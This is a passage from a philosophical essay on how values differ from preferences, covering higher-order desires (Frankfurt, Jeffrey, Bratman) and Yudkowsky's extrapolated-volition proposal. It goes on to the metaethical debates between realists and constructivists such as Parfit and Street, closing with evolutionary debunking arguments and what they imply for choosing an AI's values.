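Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, instead places values before a decision and preferences after it. He defines values as the inputs to a person's decision process, and preferences as the statistical regularities that observers find in her behaviour. He concedes that this order is not entirely true, since people notice regularities in their own behaviour and take them into account. His best guess is that the inputs are *valence*, roughly how good or bad things feel, which he suspects arises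 from the brain's efforts to reduce errors in its predictions. If so, finding out what someone values would be a question for neuroscience.

This definition discards the distinction Watson was trying to draw. If every input to a decision is a value, then the smoker's craving and a passing whim are values as much as the cellist's love of music is. A commenter on Worley's post made a related objection, that brain processes belong to a lower level of description than people's preferences do, and that "values" is the wrong word for them. Joe Edelman's account, on which values are what a person attends to when choosing, still treats values as inputs but describes them at the level of the person.

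### Two travellers

Ana and Ben both rank the train above the car and the car above the plane. Ana ranks them by how much they pollute. Ben is afraid of flying and slightly nervous in cars. Then an airline introduces a plane that produces no emissions. The scores below are invented, and higher scores are better.

| | Train | Car | Plane | Zero-emission plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who minds emissions | −1 | −3 | −9 | 0 |
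| Ben, who fears flying | −1 | −3 | −9 | −9 |

Ana now ranks the new plane first, and Ben ranks it last, tied with the old one. Neither has changed what they care about or corrected a false belief.

Nobody could have predicted this from their old ranking alone. A method that uses only a person's ranking of the train, the car and the old plane must place the new plane in the same position for Ana and Ben, because their rankings are the same. It will therefore be wrong about at least one of them. A more sophisticated method would have the same problem, because the ranking doesn't contain the information that distinguishes Ana from Ben.

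Perhaps a ranking is too crude, and we should also ask how strongly Ana and Ben feel. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2011) proposes that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more, where favouring is an attitude to a single thing. Different degrees of favouring can produce the same order, so the degrees contain more information than the ranking. But Ana and Ben have identical scores for all three of the old options, so the degrees don't distinguish them either. Rabinowicz also allows for different kinds of favouring, such as liking and admiring, which comes nearer to what we need. Ana disapproves of the old plane and Ben dreads it, and a score of −9 doesn't capture that difference.

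### A ranking of every possible option

Hausman or Armstrong could reply that the example relies on a ranking of only three things. Armstrong's preferences rank possible worlds, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take preferences to be about propositions rather than goods. The encyclopedia gives a good reason for this: whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If Ana's and Ben's rankings covered whole situations, both already included travelling on a zero-emission plane before anybody built one, and Ana and Ben ranked it differently.

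This is logically right. A ranking of every possible option would distinguish Ana from Ben, and it could even distinguish a value from a fear. Suppose Ben could take a course to cure his fear of flying. He might well rank taking the course and then flying above spending two days on a train. Ana would not want a course that cured her of caring about emissions. Adding these two options to the ranking applies Watson's cold shower test again.

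It is much less clear that anybody has such a ranking. The encyclopedia describes a person choosing among five objects who knows her favorite and so never has to rank the other four. Ana had probably never thought about zero-emission planes. When she hears of one, she works out where to rank it by thinking about emissions. We could say that she was disposed to put it first all along, but she had that disposition because she cares about emissions. On this reading, the complete ranking records all the answers she would give, and she would use her values to reach those answers. The ranking may also have gaps, just as the cellist may have no preference between more quiet and lower rent until she decides.

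An observer who has seen only a few choices is in a worse position. Leaving ties aside, Ana's ranking of three options leaves four possible places for a new one. With ten new options, more than a billion complete rankings (13!/3!) agree with her original one. Further observations would rule some of these out, but seeing where Ana places one option gives no information about any other unless the observer assumes that she treats options alike when they are similar in some respect, such as their emissions. That is an assumption about what matters to her. So an observer who hoped to use preferences alone needs something very like values to predict the choices he hasn't seen.

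Worley notes a similar difficulty. Knowing that someone likes "cake better than cookies at this precise moment" is little help in predicting what they will want next week. The more general statement "I like cake better than cookies" does cover next week, but such statements can produce circular rankings because they leave out the circumstances that determined each choice.

The example proves less than Watson or Taylor would like. To predict that Ben will refuse the new plane, an observer needs to know that he is afraid of flying, and this fear need not be one of his values. Knowing what people respond to is enough for prediction, whether or not they approve of responding that way. The distinction between valuing and wanting matters when someone proposes to act on Ben's behalf. If he merely dreads planes, a friend could do him a favour by telling him about the course, but if he thinks travelling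 slowly over land is a better way to live, the friend would be offering to cure him of something he values.

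## Wants about one's own wants

Ben's friend could decide whether to mention the course by asking Ben whether he wants to be afraid of flying. If Ben has a higher-order want to lose the fear, his friend can treat the fear as an obstacle rather than something Ben values. This method is appealing because the standard comes from Ben, and nobody else has to decide which of his attitudes are healthy. But his wish to lose the fear is also just an attitude he happens to have, so we need some reason to give it priority over the fear.

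### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of these wants in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act their *will*. A person who wants a particular desire to be their will has a *second-order volition*.

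Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Pomona College's lecture notes describe Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel the craving his addicted patients feel, so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. In an example from MIT's lecture notes, someone wishes she wanted to give all her money to charity, because the desire would show that she was an excellent person. She would still think it terrible to give the money away, so anyone who did so for her because of that wish would have misunderstood her.

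Frankfurt compares three addicts:

- The *unwilling addict* craves the drug and wants the craving not to move him. It moves him anyway, and he can say that he takes the drug against his will.
- The *willing addict* has the same craving and is delighted with it. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, the comparison extends to what he would do if the craving faded, which is to try to get it back.
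- The *wanton* addict craves the drug and may also want to stay off it, but he doesn't care which desire wins.

On Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict's will is not free, because it isn't the will he wants. The willing addict takes the drug freely but, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, still lacks free will, because the desire he acts on is only by coincidence one he wants to act on.

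Frankfurt thinks that animals and small children are wantons, and that wantons are not persons. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes call this a bit stipulative, since we would surely still call an adult without second-order volitions a person. The wanton addict is a problem for anyone who hopes to help people by consulting their higher-order wants, because he has two conflicting desires and no higher-order want that favors either.

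### Preferences among preferences

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave these attitudes a notation in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974). In Jeffrey's theory people rank propositions, and "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so a person can rank that too. Let S stand for smoking and A for abstaining, and read "S pref A" as "I prefer S to A". Two lines then describe an unhappy smoker:

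S pref A

(A pref S) pref (S pref A)

He prefers smoking to abstaining, and he would prefer to have the opposite preference.

It isn't obvious that a consistent person can be like this. If the smoker cares only about whether he smokes, he should rank preferring to abstain lower, because that preference would lead him to abstain, and he ranks abstaining lower. This contradicts the second line. So we have to suppose that he also cares about something besides the act, such as what it is like to live with the craving. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

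| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Has the craving | 5 | 3 |
| Has lost the craving | 1 | 7 |

As long as he has the craving, he prefers smoking, which scores 5, to abstaining, which scores 3. But he would most like to lose the craving and abstain, which scores 7. His preference about his preferences is now consistent, and it gives him an excellent reason to take a pill that ends the craving. It gives him no reason to refuse the cigarette in his hand if the craving will stay whatever he does. If refusing would weaken the craving, he has a reason to refuse, but only because refusing, like the pill, would reduce the craving.

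Many smokers instead think it would be better to abstain even with the craving, so for them the 3 should be a 6. They also wish to lose the craving, but that wish isn't needed to explain why they should put the cigarette down, since they already rank abstaining above smoking. They smoke despite that ranking.

Amartya Sen proposed in *Rational Fools* (1977) the more general idea that a person could rank all the possible rankings of her options, not just her actual ranking and its opposite. With three options and no ties, she could order the six possible rankings from best to worst. Sen wanted to represent moral judgement this way because someone can think one ranking morally best and another second best while acting on a third.

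Sen's work on the prisoner's dilemma shows how someone's current preferences might give him a reason to want different ones. Each of two selfish prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both keep quiet. If both acted as though they cared about each other, both would keep quiet, and each would do better by his own selfish ranking. Ji, in *Preference over preferences*, defines preferring a preference in a similar way, as preferring to behave as if one held it. That definition suits the prisoners but suits the unhappy smoker less well, since behaving as if he had no craving is what he finds so unpleasant.

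In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis held that, roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He explained valuing as a second-order desire: to value something is to desire to desire it. The cellist values playing in this sense, since she wants to go on wanting to play.

An undercover policeman posing as an addict might also pass Lewis's test. He might want to have a real craving and be moved by it, so that the dealers believe him, even though he doesn't value the drug. Lewis's defenders could exclude him by counting only the desires people want for their own sake. The cellist is a harder case, since she presumably wants to keep her love of music because she thinks music is worth loving. If so, she wants the desire because she values the music, and Lewis has the explanation backwards. Her second-order desire would still be good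 evidence of what she values.

### The regress

One objection is that if a want has authority only when another want supports it, it is hard to see how any want could have authority.

1. The unwilling addict's craving moves him, but it has no authority over what he should do, because he doesn't endorse it.
2. So a want has authority only if the person has a further want that endorses it.
3. His want to be free of the craving is itself a want. By step 2, it has authority only if a third-order want endorses it.
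4. The third-order want needs a fourth-order want, and so on without end.
5. Nobody has an endless series of wants, so none of his wants has authority.

We could avoid the conclusion by saying that some want in the series has authority without endorsement. But then we would need to explain why the craving couldn't have authority in the same way.

Third-order wants occur in ordinary life. A. C. W. Bethel's *Wanting to Want* (1980) describes someone who wants a Porsche and also wants not to want one. He might conclude that he ought to get rid of the second want because it is spoiling his fun. It would be odd to tell him that he must side with that want just because it is about another want.

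Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, so that questions about further endorsement don't arise. Gary Watson called this arbitrary, since the person is just refusing to go any higher. As Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later admitted that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

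In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt tried to explain a person's commitment to a desire by comparing it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the answer, then check the check, and so on for ever. She can reasonably stop once she is confident that more checking would give the same result. Similarly, a person can commit herself *wholeheartedly* to a desire when she expects that further reflection would not change her mind.

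This does make stopping less arbitrary. But a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, and checking is worthwhile because it makes a mistake less likely. It isn't clear what would count as a mistake about a desire. If the person is predicting only that she won't change her mind, she may be wrong, as many people have been about marriages and political causes, and being right would show only that she is steady.

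Frankfurt later argued that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no restlessness about it and no interest in changing it. Satisfaction is the absence of a want, so it doesn't need endorsement from a higher want. But someone can also lack interest in changing a desire because she is exhausted or depressed. James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, objects that this account still depends on the person's attitudes towards her desires, and proposes an objective test instead.

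On Richard Holton's reading of Frankfurt in *Identification* (2009), identifying with a desire means accepting it, which is different from endorsing it. The cellist might accept that she envies better players, and stop pretending otherwise, without thinking that her envy gives her any reason to act. Acceptance could settle whether the envy is hers, but a friend deciding whether to help her act on it would still have no answer.

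Michael Bratman, in *Structures of Agency* (2007), looks for the authority in a different kind of attitude. A *self-governing policy* is a general intention about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. A man might have a policy of never counting his wish for revenge in favour of anything. He can still feel the wish, but he doesn't treat it as a reason. Because policies are intentions, they settle what to do in a way that wants don't. They also connect what a person does this year with what she did last year and plans to do next year. Bratman thinks a policy has the authority to determine where she stands because it connects her life over time in this way, provided that it doesn't clash with her other policies.

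This seems the best reply to the regress. It explains why a policy has more claim to represent someone than a passing wish about her wishes, without requiring a policy about the policy. Peeters similarly concedes that Frankfurt's later attempts stop the regress, but denies that they explain what makes someone a person.

### When the higher-order want is the problem

Stopping the regress doesn't show that we have stopped in the right place. People acquire wants about their wants from parents, churches, friends and advertisers, as they do their other wants. Irving Thalberg asks whether someone has less autonomy when he acts on an attitude that came from childhood conditioning or brainwashing. The same doubt applies to wants about wants.

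A man whose parents taught him that sexual attraction to other men is disgusting might be attracted to men, want not to be, and want the attraction never to move him to act. His wants have the same structure as the unwilling addict's. If we side with the addict against his craving because he has a higher-order want against it, we have to side with this man's shame against his desire. Most of us think the shame is the defect and the desire is healthy, but we can't reach that conclusion by comparing the orders of his wants.

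Nomy Arpaly discusses a similar case from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Having grown up in a slave-owning society, he feels guilty because he believes he is stealing Jim from his owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and feels that he has done wrong. Arpaly argues that Huck still deserves moral credit because he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being and responds to that, even though he couldn't state it as a reason.

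Huck's conscience contains moral beliefs as well as wants about his own feelings, so the case is also awkward for Watson, who would give authority to what Huck judges best. Huck's judgement is as bad as his shame about being soft. A follower of Frankfurt could insist that Huck wants to turn Jim in, in the sense that matters for self-government, and that we should be glad he fails. That position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that acting on someone's higher-order wants generally helps him to act well.

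Frankfurt's wholeheartedness gives some protection here, because Huck and the ashamed man are likely to be torn. While the man is torn, he has not identified with his shame, so nobody can claim to speak for him by acting on it. Frankfurt himself regarded such division as a misfortune. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, cites his remark that a severe enough conflict among someone's second-order desires "destroys him as a person". *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises the underlying ideal of a healthy self as a harmonious unity, and argues that this ideal has a substantial drawback. The ashamed man's inner conflict, for example, may be his best chance of discovering that his parents were wrong, and he would be worse off if he became wholeheartedly ashamed.

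Bratman's appeal to policies does not handle his case any better. He could have a policy of never treating his attraction as a reason for anything, and follow it for forty years while it shaped his marriage, his choice of friends and where he lived. The policy would have a strong claim to speak for him by Bratman's standard, because so much of his life would depend on it.

Another reply is to require that a person's endorsement stay stable under reflection. We would ask what the man would endorse after thinking long and hard about where his shame came from, not just what he endorses now. This would often help. His shame may rest on a belief that men like him harm children or can't love anyone, and it may disappear when he learns that this is false, which would be a correction like Fred's with the boxes.

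But suppose the shame survives and two treatments are available. One removes the shame, the other removes the attraction, and both work perfectly. After the first, he is happy with a man and thinks with horror of the years he spent hating himself. After the second, he is relieved that the attraction has gone and would never want it back. However long he reflected, he would still be glad of whichever treatment he had. Both outcomes are stable, so we can't use stability to choose between the treatments. Stability is useful for ruling out a treatment he would later regret, but he would regret neither of these.

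### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on people's extrapolated wishes relies on higher-order wants in several places. One of its conditions is that we imagine people as "more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky explains this with another story about Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve.

Fred says that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky then imagines looking inside Fred's mind, where he finds the following:

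- Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the talk of protecting people is a rationalisation.
- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
- Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that there are no such beings.
- If his hatred diminished, he would reject his desire to kill Steve and be horrified that he ever had it.

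Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's *volition*, his term for what Fred would want after extrapolation. He adds that he would not kill Steve in any case, and is asking only whether doing so would help Fred. He calls this a *medium-distance* extrapolation because Fred would accept it only after much education and argument. He thinks that if people could routinely modify their own minds, the extrapolation would seem as simple as telling Fred which box has the diamond.

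The conclusion is plausible, but it depends less on Fred's wish to hate nobody than it first appears. Fred is mistaken about why he wants Steve dead. Once he admits that his motive is hatred, his current belief about hatred implies that the killing is wrong. The argument would still hold if he had no wish to become a better person.

A different Fred might have neither the principle nor the rationalisation. He knows he hates Steve, thinks hatred is a good reason to kill, and wishes he hated nobody because hatred is exhausting. That wish gives him a reason to want something that would calm him down. It doesn't follow that he should spare Steve while he still hates him, just as wishing she weren't hungry doesn't give someone a reason to skip dinner. Fred might even think that killing Steve would quickly bring him some peace.

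A Fred without hatred would look back on killing Steve with horror, but a Fred with less compassion would look back on it with satisfaction. Yudkowsky needs a reason to consult the first Fred rather than the second. Fred's higher-order wants provide one, because he wants to lose his hatred and doesn't want to lose his compassion. The Fred without hatred then condemns the killing because of what he cares about, which presumably includes Steve's life.

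Consulting the person someone wishes he were can be dangerous. Suppose Fred had instead grown up in a clan that admires revenge. He has no wish to kill Steve, but, like Huck, he is ashamed of his mercy, and he hopes to become a harder man. That hope, too, would grow stronger over the years, and the harder man would despise him for having let Steve live. If we consulted that man, he would favor killing Steve.

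Yudkowsky has three answers. The extrapolated Fred would also know more, think better and have grown up in the company of other people, and he might then lose his admiration for revenge. The proposal is also for humanity as a whole, so one clan's wishes would not decide much. Finally, Yudkowsky wants distant extrapolations to have much more power to prevent things than to bring them about, so the harder man's demand for a killing would have to meet a far higher standard than the gentler man's plea to stop. This last answer seems right even for a single person. But it requires special justification for killing Steve, and that requirement doesn't come from Fred's wish to be hard.

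Yudkowsky would not allow human beings to make either extrapolation about each other. He thinks people extrapolate too unreliably, and are too fond of running other people's lives, to go beyond what a friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's friend should stop him for Steve's sake, but should not claim to be carrying out Fred's real wishes.

### Three kinds of want

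A want can *ground* a preference by giving the person a reason to rank one option above another, or it can only *filter* preferences, ruling some out without giving reasons for the rest. Wants about which desires to have, how to reason, and how other people should interpret us differ in which of these they do.

Wants about which desires to have can ground preferences for actions that change or preserve a desire. Ben's wish to be rid of his fear is a reason to take the course, and the smoker's wish to be rid of his craving is a reason to take the pill. Whether such a want also gives someone a reason for or against an ordinary action depends on whether he cares which desire moves him to act. A smoker with an hour to live can't change his future wants by refusing a last cigarette. If he wished only that he didn't have the craving, that wish gives him no reason to refuse. If he also wants not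 to act on the craving in his last hour, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Smoking would go directly against it, so he has a reason to refuse, though he could sensibly decide that the comfort of the cigarette matters more.

Wants about how to reason can rule out some of a person's preferences, but they don't determine what she should prefer instead. Leonard Savage's wish to obey his own theory ruled out his original pair of answers to Allais's gambles, but he had to consult how much he wanted the money to decide which one to change. Similarly, Fred's wish not to let hatred decide for him would rule out his preference for killing Steve, but it wouldn't settle whether to avoid Steve, forgive him or call the police. A person who wants to reason carefully may lose a lot of preferences this way, but those that remain rest on other things she cares about.

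*How to be interpreted.* A gambler might give his friend his wallet at noon and say, "Whatever I tell you tonight, don't give it back." He is telling his friend which of his later requests to count, more than expressing a preference between roulette and an evening at home. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would check whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before working out what that volition is. This check is also a filter, and it can't be the first step, because the AI has to interpret something Fred has said or done before it can learn how he wants to be interpreted. So Yudkowsky's design starts with a procedure that the programmers choose, which could later rewrite or replace itself.

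At midnight the gambler asks for the wallet and says that he was being silly at noon. He has now given two instructions about how to interpret him, both of the same order. His friend may still be right to keep the wallet. If so, that is because the gambler was thinking about his rent and his children when he gave the first instruction, and is now thinking about the next spin of the wheel.

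## Whether values can be mistaken as well

The gambler's friend kept the wallet because he knew the gambler cares about his children. The friend would probably have found it strange to be asked whether the gambler is *right* to care about them. He could use that value to correct what the gambler said at midnight, but he had no obvious basis for correcting the value itself.

Some people conclude that preferences can be wrong and values cannot. Their argument goes roughly like this:

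1. An attitude is mistaken only if it fails to meet some standard.
2. We judge a person's preferences by the facts and by her final values.
3. She doesn't hold a final value for the sake of anything further, so it is the last standard she has.
4. So there is nothing left for her final values to fail to meet, and they cannot be mistaken.

The conclusion follows only if every standard comes from the person herself. The philosopher Sharon Street accepts this assumption, claiming that "there are no judgement-independent standards of correctness in the normative domain" (quoted in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif, 2025). Derek Parfit rejected it. In *Interview: Derek Parfit* (Parfit, 1995), he said that many philosophers and economists had come to believe that people can have reasons for acting but not for caring, except derivatively. In *Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit, 2001),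 he held that facts give us reasons whether or not we know about them. For example, a man has a reason not to jump into a frozen canal even if he hasn't noticed the ice. Parfit thought there were reasons for caring as well, so what a pain feels like could be a reason to mind it even for someone who doesn't.

The third step has a problem, because most people have more than one final value. Street imagines one simple organism that values only its own survival and another that values only its own death. She says that neither value is correct or incorrect, since neither organism has another value to check it against. The first organism can still make a mistake by eating a plant it doesn't know is poisonous, but that is a mistake about the plant. The cellist, by contrast, cares about music, her friends and her health, so she can judge each of these by the others even if she holds none of them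 as a means to something else.

### Realists, constructivists and subjectivists

A *moral realist* thinks that some facts about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. A *subjectivist* thinks that a person's reasons come in the end from what she wants or cares about, usually once her factual errors are out of the way. A *constructivist* thinks that a value judgement is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other value judgements. (Some writers call constructivists subjectivists too, and Greif argues that Street's view is just a kind of individual relativism.)

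Constructivists disagree about how much this scrutiny can establish. According to Walden's *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard believe that anyone who reasons about what to do is thereby committed to some moral requirements. Humean constructivists such as Street believe the results depend on what a person happened to value at the start.

The disagreement is easiest to see with some very odd people, whom philosophers invented to test these views.

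| | Realist | Humean constructivist | Subjectivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren Quinn's man turns on every radio he sees, for no purpose | He has no reason to, since nothing is good about it | He isn't valuing anything unless he sees a reason to do it | He has a reason only if a bare urge is enough to give one |
| John Rawls's man enjoys nothing except counting blades of grass | He is wasting his life, unless pleasure is all that matters | He is right to count if none of his other values tells against it | Counting is good for him |
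| Parfit's man doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays | He is irrational | He has no reason to avoid the pain if his indifference is coherent | He has no reason to avoid the pain in advance |
| Caligula tortures people for fun, with no false beliefs or conflicting values | What he values is evil | He has most reason to torture | He has reason to torture |

The man in Quinn's example is disposed to turn radios on, though he doesn't want music or news and isn't trying to avoid silence. Quinn used the case to argue that an urge alone gives a person no reason to act. This counts against a crude subjectivism, but it isn't an example of a mistaken value, because the man sees nothing in favour of what he does. Street can accept Quinn's point, since she distinguishes valuing from mere desire. As Walden explains, she does so partly because someone who values a thing experiences some features of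 the world as calling for a response.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls describes the grass-counter as an intelligent man who enjoys counting blades of grass and earns his living by solving mathematical problems. Rawls says we would first look for some other explanation, such as a neurosis, but if the man can't enjoy anything else and can't change, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him. Realists could agree. A realist who thinks only pleasure is good would count the man's enjoyment as good, while one who also values friendship and knowledge would say he is missing a great deal. Even then, the man may be unlucky rather than mistaken. He would be a better candidate for a mistake if he said that counting grass was a finer thing to do with a life than raising children.

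### Pain on Tuesdays

Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except for its Tuesdays. He always prefers "great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day" (quoted in *examples of irrational desires*, 2007). When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anybody would. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, so we can't correct him by telling him a fact. The complaint against him is that he treats like cases differently for no reason.

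Street defended such a man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways she reads the case. On the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so every Tuesday he wakes up appalled at the operation he has scheduled for himself. He is then almost like two people sharing a body, one of whom keeps plotting against the other. On the second, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels the pain with the detachment of a monk walking over hot coals and may not really suffer from it, in which case it is sensible for him to schedule his operations on Tuesdays.

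*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy experiences pain differently on Tuesdays, and proposes a test. A machine can give Indy the complete experience of intense suffering on a Tuesday, while making him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. Or it can give him moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering on Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday, his detachment no longer makes the choice look reasonable.

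The test isolates the attitude well, but the judgment that the attitude is irrational then rests on intuition, and Street could say that the intuition only expresses what the rest of us value. She also has a better way to criticise most people who might resemble Parfit's man. If such a person wants to avoid pain on Mondays because of how it feels, that reason applies equally to Tuesdays, and he is wrong by his own standard. This criticism fails only if he thinks that a day's being a Tuesday matters in itself, and it is hard to find anyone who thinks that.

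Parfit's *Within-a-Mile Altruist*, who cares only about people less than a mile away, is closer to real life, since many people care more about their neighbours than about strangers abroad. Some philosophers consider this as arbitrary as ignoring Tuesdays, while others think that living among people gives us special reasons to care about them. The principle of treating like cases alike can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which cases are alike.

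### The coherent Caligula

Caligula is the hardest of the four to excuse. Allan Gibbard described him in 1999 as someone whose goal is to inflict as much suffering as possible, and Street accepts what her theory implies about him. Greif concludes that on her view Caligula's conduct would be right. "Right" here means only that he has most reason to act this way. Everyone else may have excellent reasons to lock him up. But Street can't say that Caligula is overlooking a reason to stop, because she takes the standards for a person's reasons from that person's own standpoint, not from that of whoever is judging him.

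Korsgaard would deny that Caligula could be coherent. She thinks he commits himself to the Categorical Imperative, Kant's basic moral principle, just by reasoning about what to do. If that argument worked, a constructivist could condemn him without appealing to anything outside his own standpoint. But Caligula may agree that his ends matter to him and ask why that should make his victims' ends matter to him too.

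Walden suggests that some standards lie between what every reasoner is committed to and what a particular person happens to value. His example is Igor, who challenges a man to a duel over an insult and later joins a museum queue without considering whether to walk past it. Igor absorbed the ways of an honour culture and the practice of queuing much as he absorbed the grammar of his language, which he didn't choose but which shapes what he says. Walden argues that absorbed practices like these can help determine which value judgements are correct for someone. We could then criticise a person by standards beyond the values he would list. This offers little protection against a bad society, however, since Igor might satisfy the standards of his honour culture by killing a man.

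Street's followers can reply that our horror at Caligula comes from our own values and is no evidence of a fact he has missed. The case therefore doesn't refute them, but it does make the missing assumption in the last-standard argument look harder to accept, so they need to give a reason for it. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard handout, makes the same demand with a different example. If your neighbour judges that you must get to Rome at once, and flying is the only way, his judgements entail that you should fly, but it doesn't follow that you actually should. Street has to explain why your own judgements settle what you have reason to do when your neighbour's don't, and the handout argues that she can't do so just by analysing what valuing is.

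### Mistakes a subjectivist can accept

A subjectivist can accept that someone is wrong about what she values. Suppose the cellist believes she plays for love of the music. An injury ends her concerts but leaves her able to play at home, and she finds that she never takes the instrument out. She had valued the applause, so her belief about herself was false, and an AI that only asked her what mattered to her would have recorded the wrong answer.

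A person's values can also conflict in a way that makes at least one of their judgements wrong. Street describes Alex, who values both the pleasure of smoking and his long-term health. He also badly wants to complete certain projects in his seventies. Given how much these projects matter to him, he may be putting too little weight on his health, which would be a mistake by his own standards.

Greif asks what happens if Alex understands all of this, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. Alex may be underestimating how much he values his health, or he may now value it less, in which case he has made no mistake. Greif thinks Street's theory gives us no way to distinguish these cases. In practice, we can often tell by watching Alex for longer. If he is buying nicotine patches and apologising to his daughter a few days later, he probably hadn't changed his values. But people do drift away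 from their values, and there may be no exact day on which Alex stops being weak-willed and starts preferring to smoke.

Street also needs a rule for deciding which value should give way. The Harvard handout illustrates this with Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chilli and to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street would give priority to whichever judgement is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to the rest of what she values. This rule gives a sensible answer about the chilli, but it works less well for the man who was ashamed of his attraction to men, since his shame may well be more central than the attraction.

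In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, meaning having inconsistent desires and leaving them unresolved, is sometimes appropriate. For example, someone who is both glad and sorry that her son is moving abroad is not making a mistake.

A value may also depend on something that doesn't exist, like the believer's wish to praise God in heaven if there is no heaven. Hubin's *Irrational Desires* mentions the desire to prove a theorem that, unknown to anyone, is unprovable, but sets such desires aside as a special case. They matter here because a mathematician might have organised her life around that proof. Even a strict follower of Hume can tell her that her project rests on a false belief. If she still loves mathematics, she can find another theorem. But if she cared only about this one, she has to look for something to replace it, as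 the believer does.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who are still learning to value something. A student takes a class in classical music because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. She doesn't love the music yet, so she can't be acting on that love. Callard says she acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she grasps only in part. She may promise herself a good dinner afterwards to get herself to the concert hall, but dinner can't be her whole reason, because she would mind sleeping through the symphony.

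Callard's student already regards her lack of interest in music as a shortcoming, even though she can't say exactly what she is missing. A subjectivist could reply that she has a second-order desire to love music and is acting on it. This describes her motive but doesn't explain why she sees loving music as an improvement and not just a change. A realist can say that the music is worth loving and she is starting to notice. The subjectivist can point out that people also learn to love cruelty, and may then think they used to be missing something too. Feeling that one has learned to see a value is therefore not enough to show that it was there.

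### Evolutionary debunking

Street's main argument that no standards exist outside us is based on evolution. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) introduces arguments of this type with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it.

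An *evolutionary debunking argument* claims that natural selection shaped our values and that selection doesn't track the truth about what is valuable. If both claims are right, our values are unjustified. Street published a version in 2006 that covers all our values. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not children are objectively worth caring for. She thinks it extremely unlikely that our values match any objective truths about value, because knowing such truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce. She concludes that things are valuable because we value them.

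Other arguments target particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine the case for egoism but not for impartial benevolence. François Jaquet argues that our preference for our own species comes from our tribal tendencies and is unjustified. These local arguments are easier to believe because they leave us other values for judging the suspect ones.

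Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, grants that evolution has profoundly influenced our moral judgements but argues that, for the most part, we can't conclude from this what ultimately makes them true. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) defends another reply. Street points out that a different community could have used the word "good" for a different property, and that nothing independent of everyone's attitudes would make one use better than the other. Timothy Williamson asks why this should stop both communities from stating truths that don't depend on their attitudes. He seems right about what the two words mean. But someone who knew both languages would still have to decide which property to care about, which his reply doesn't address.

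Dale and Saad think evolution could have misled us about what is valuable even if our attitudes determine what is valuable. On one view, moral facts are whatever people's moral attitudes would settle on after full information and reflection. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would give up that belief once she learned why humans evolved to have it, then evidence about its evolution is evidence that it is false. Street's own theory therefore allows some evolved values to be mistaken.

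Dale and Saad argue that anyone choosing values for an AI has to face these arguments, whichever of the usual targets they choose. If the AI is to act on what people would prefer if they were informed, it has to abandon any values those people would abandon on learning where the values came from. If it is to follow a vote or some other procedure, a debunking argument could affect who should have a say. For example, people may dismiss the interests of digital minds only because their ancestors had no chance to cooperate with such minds. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, only appears to avoid the most ambitious argument, because the decision to give that instruction is itself a value judgement that evolution may have distorted.

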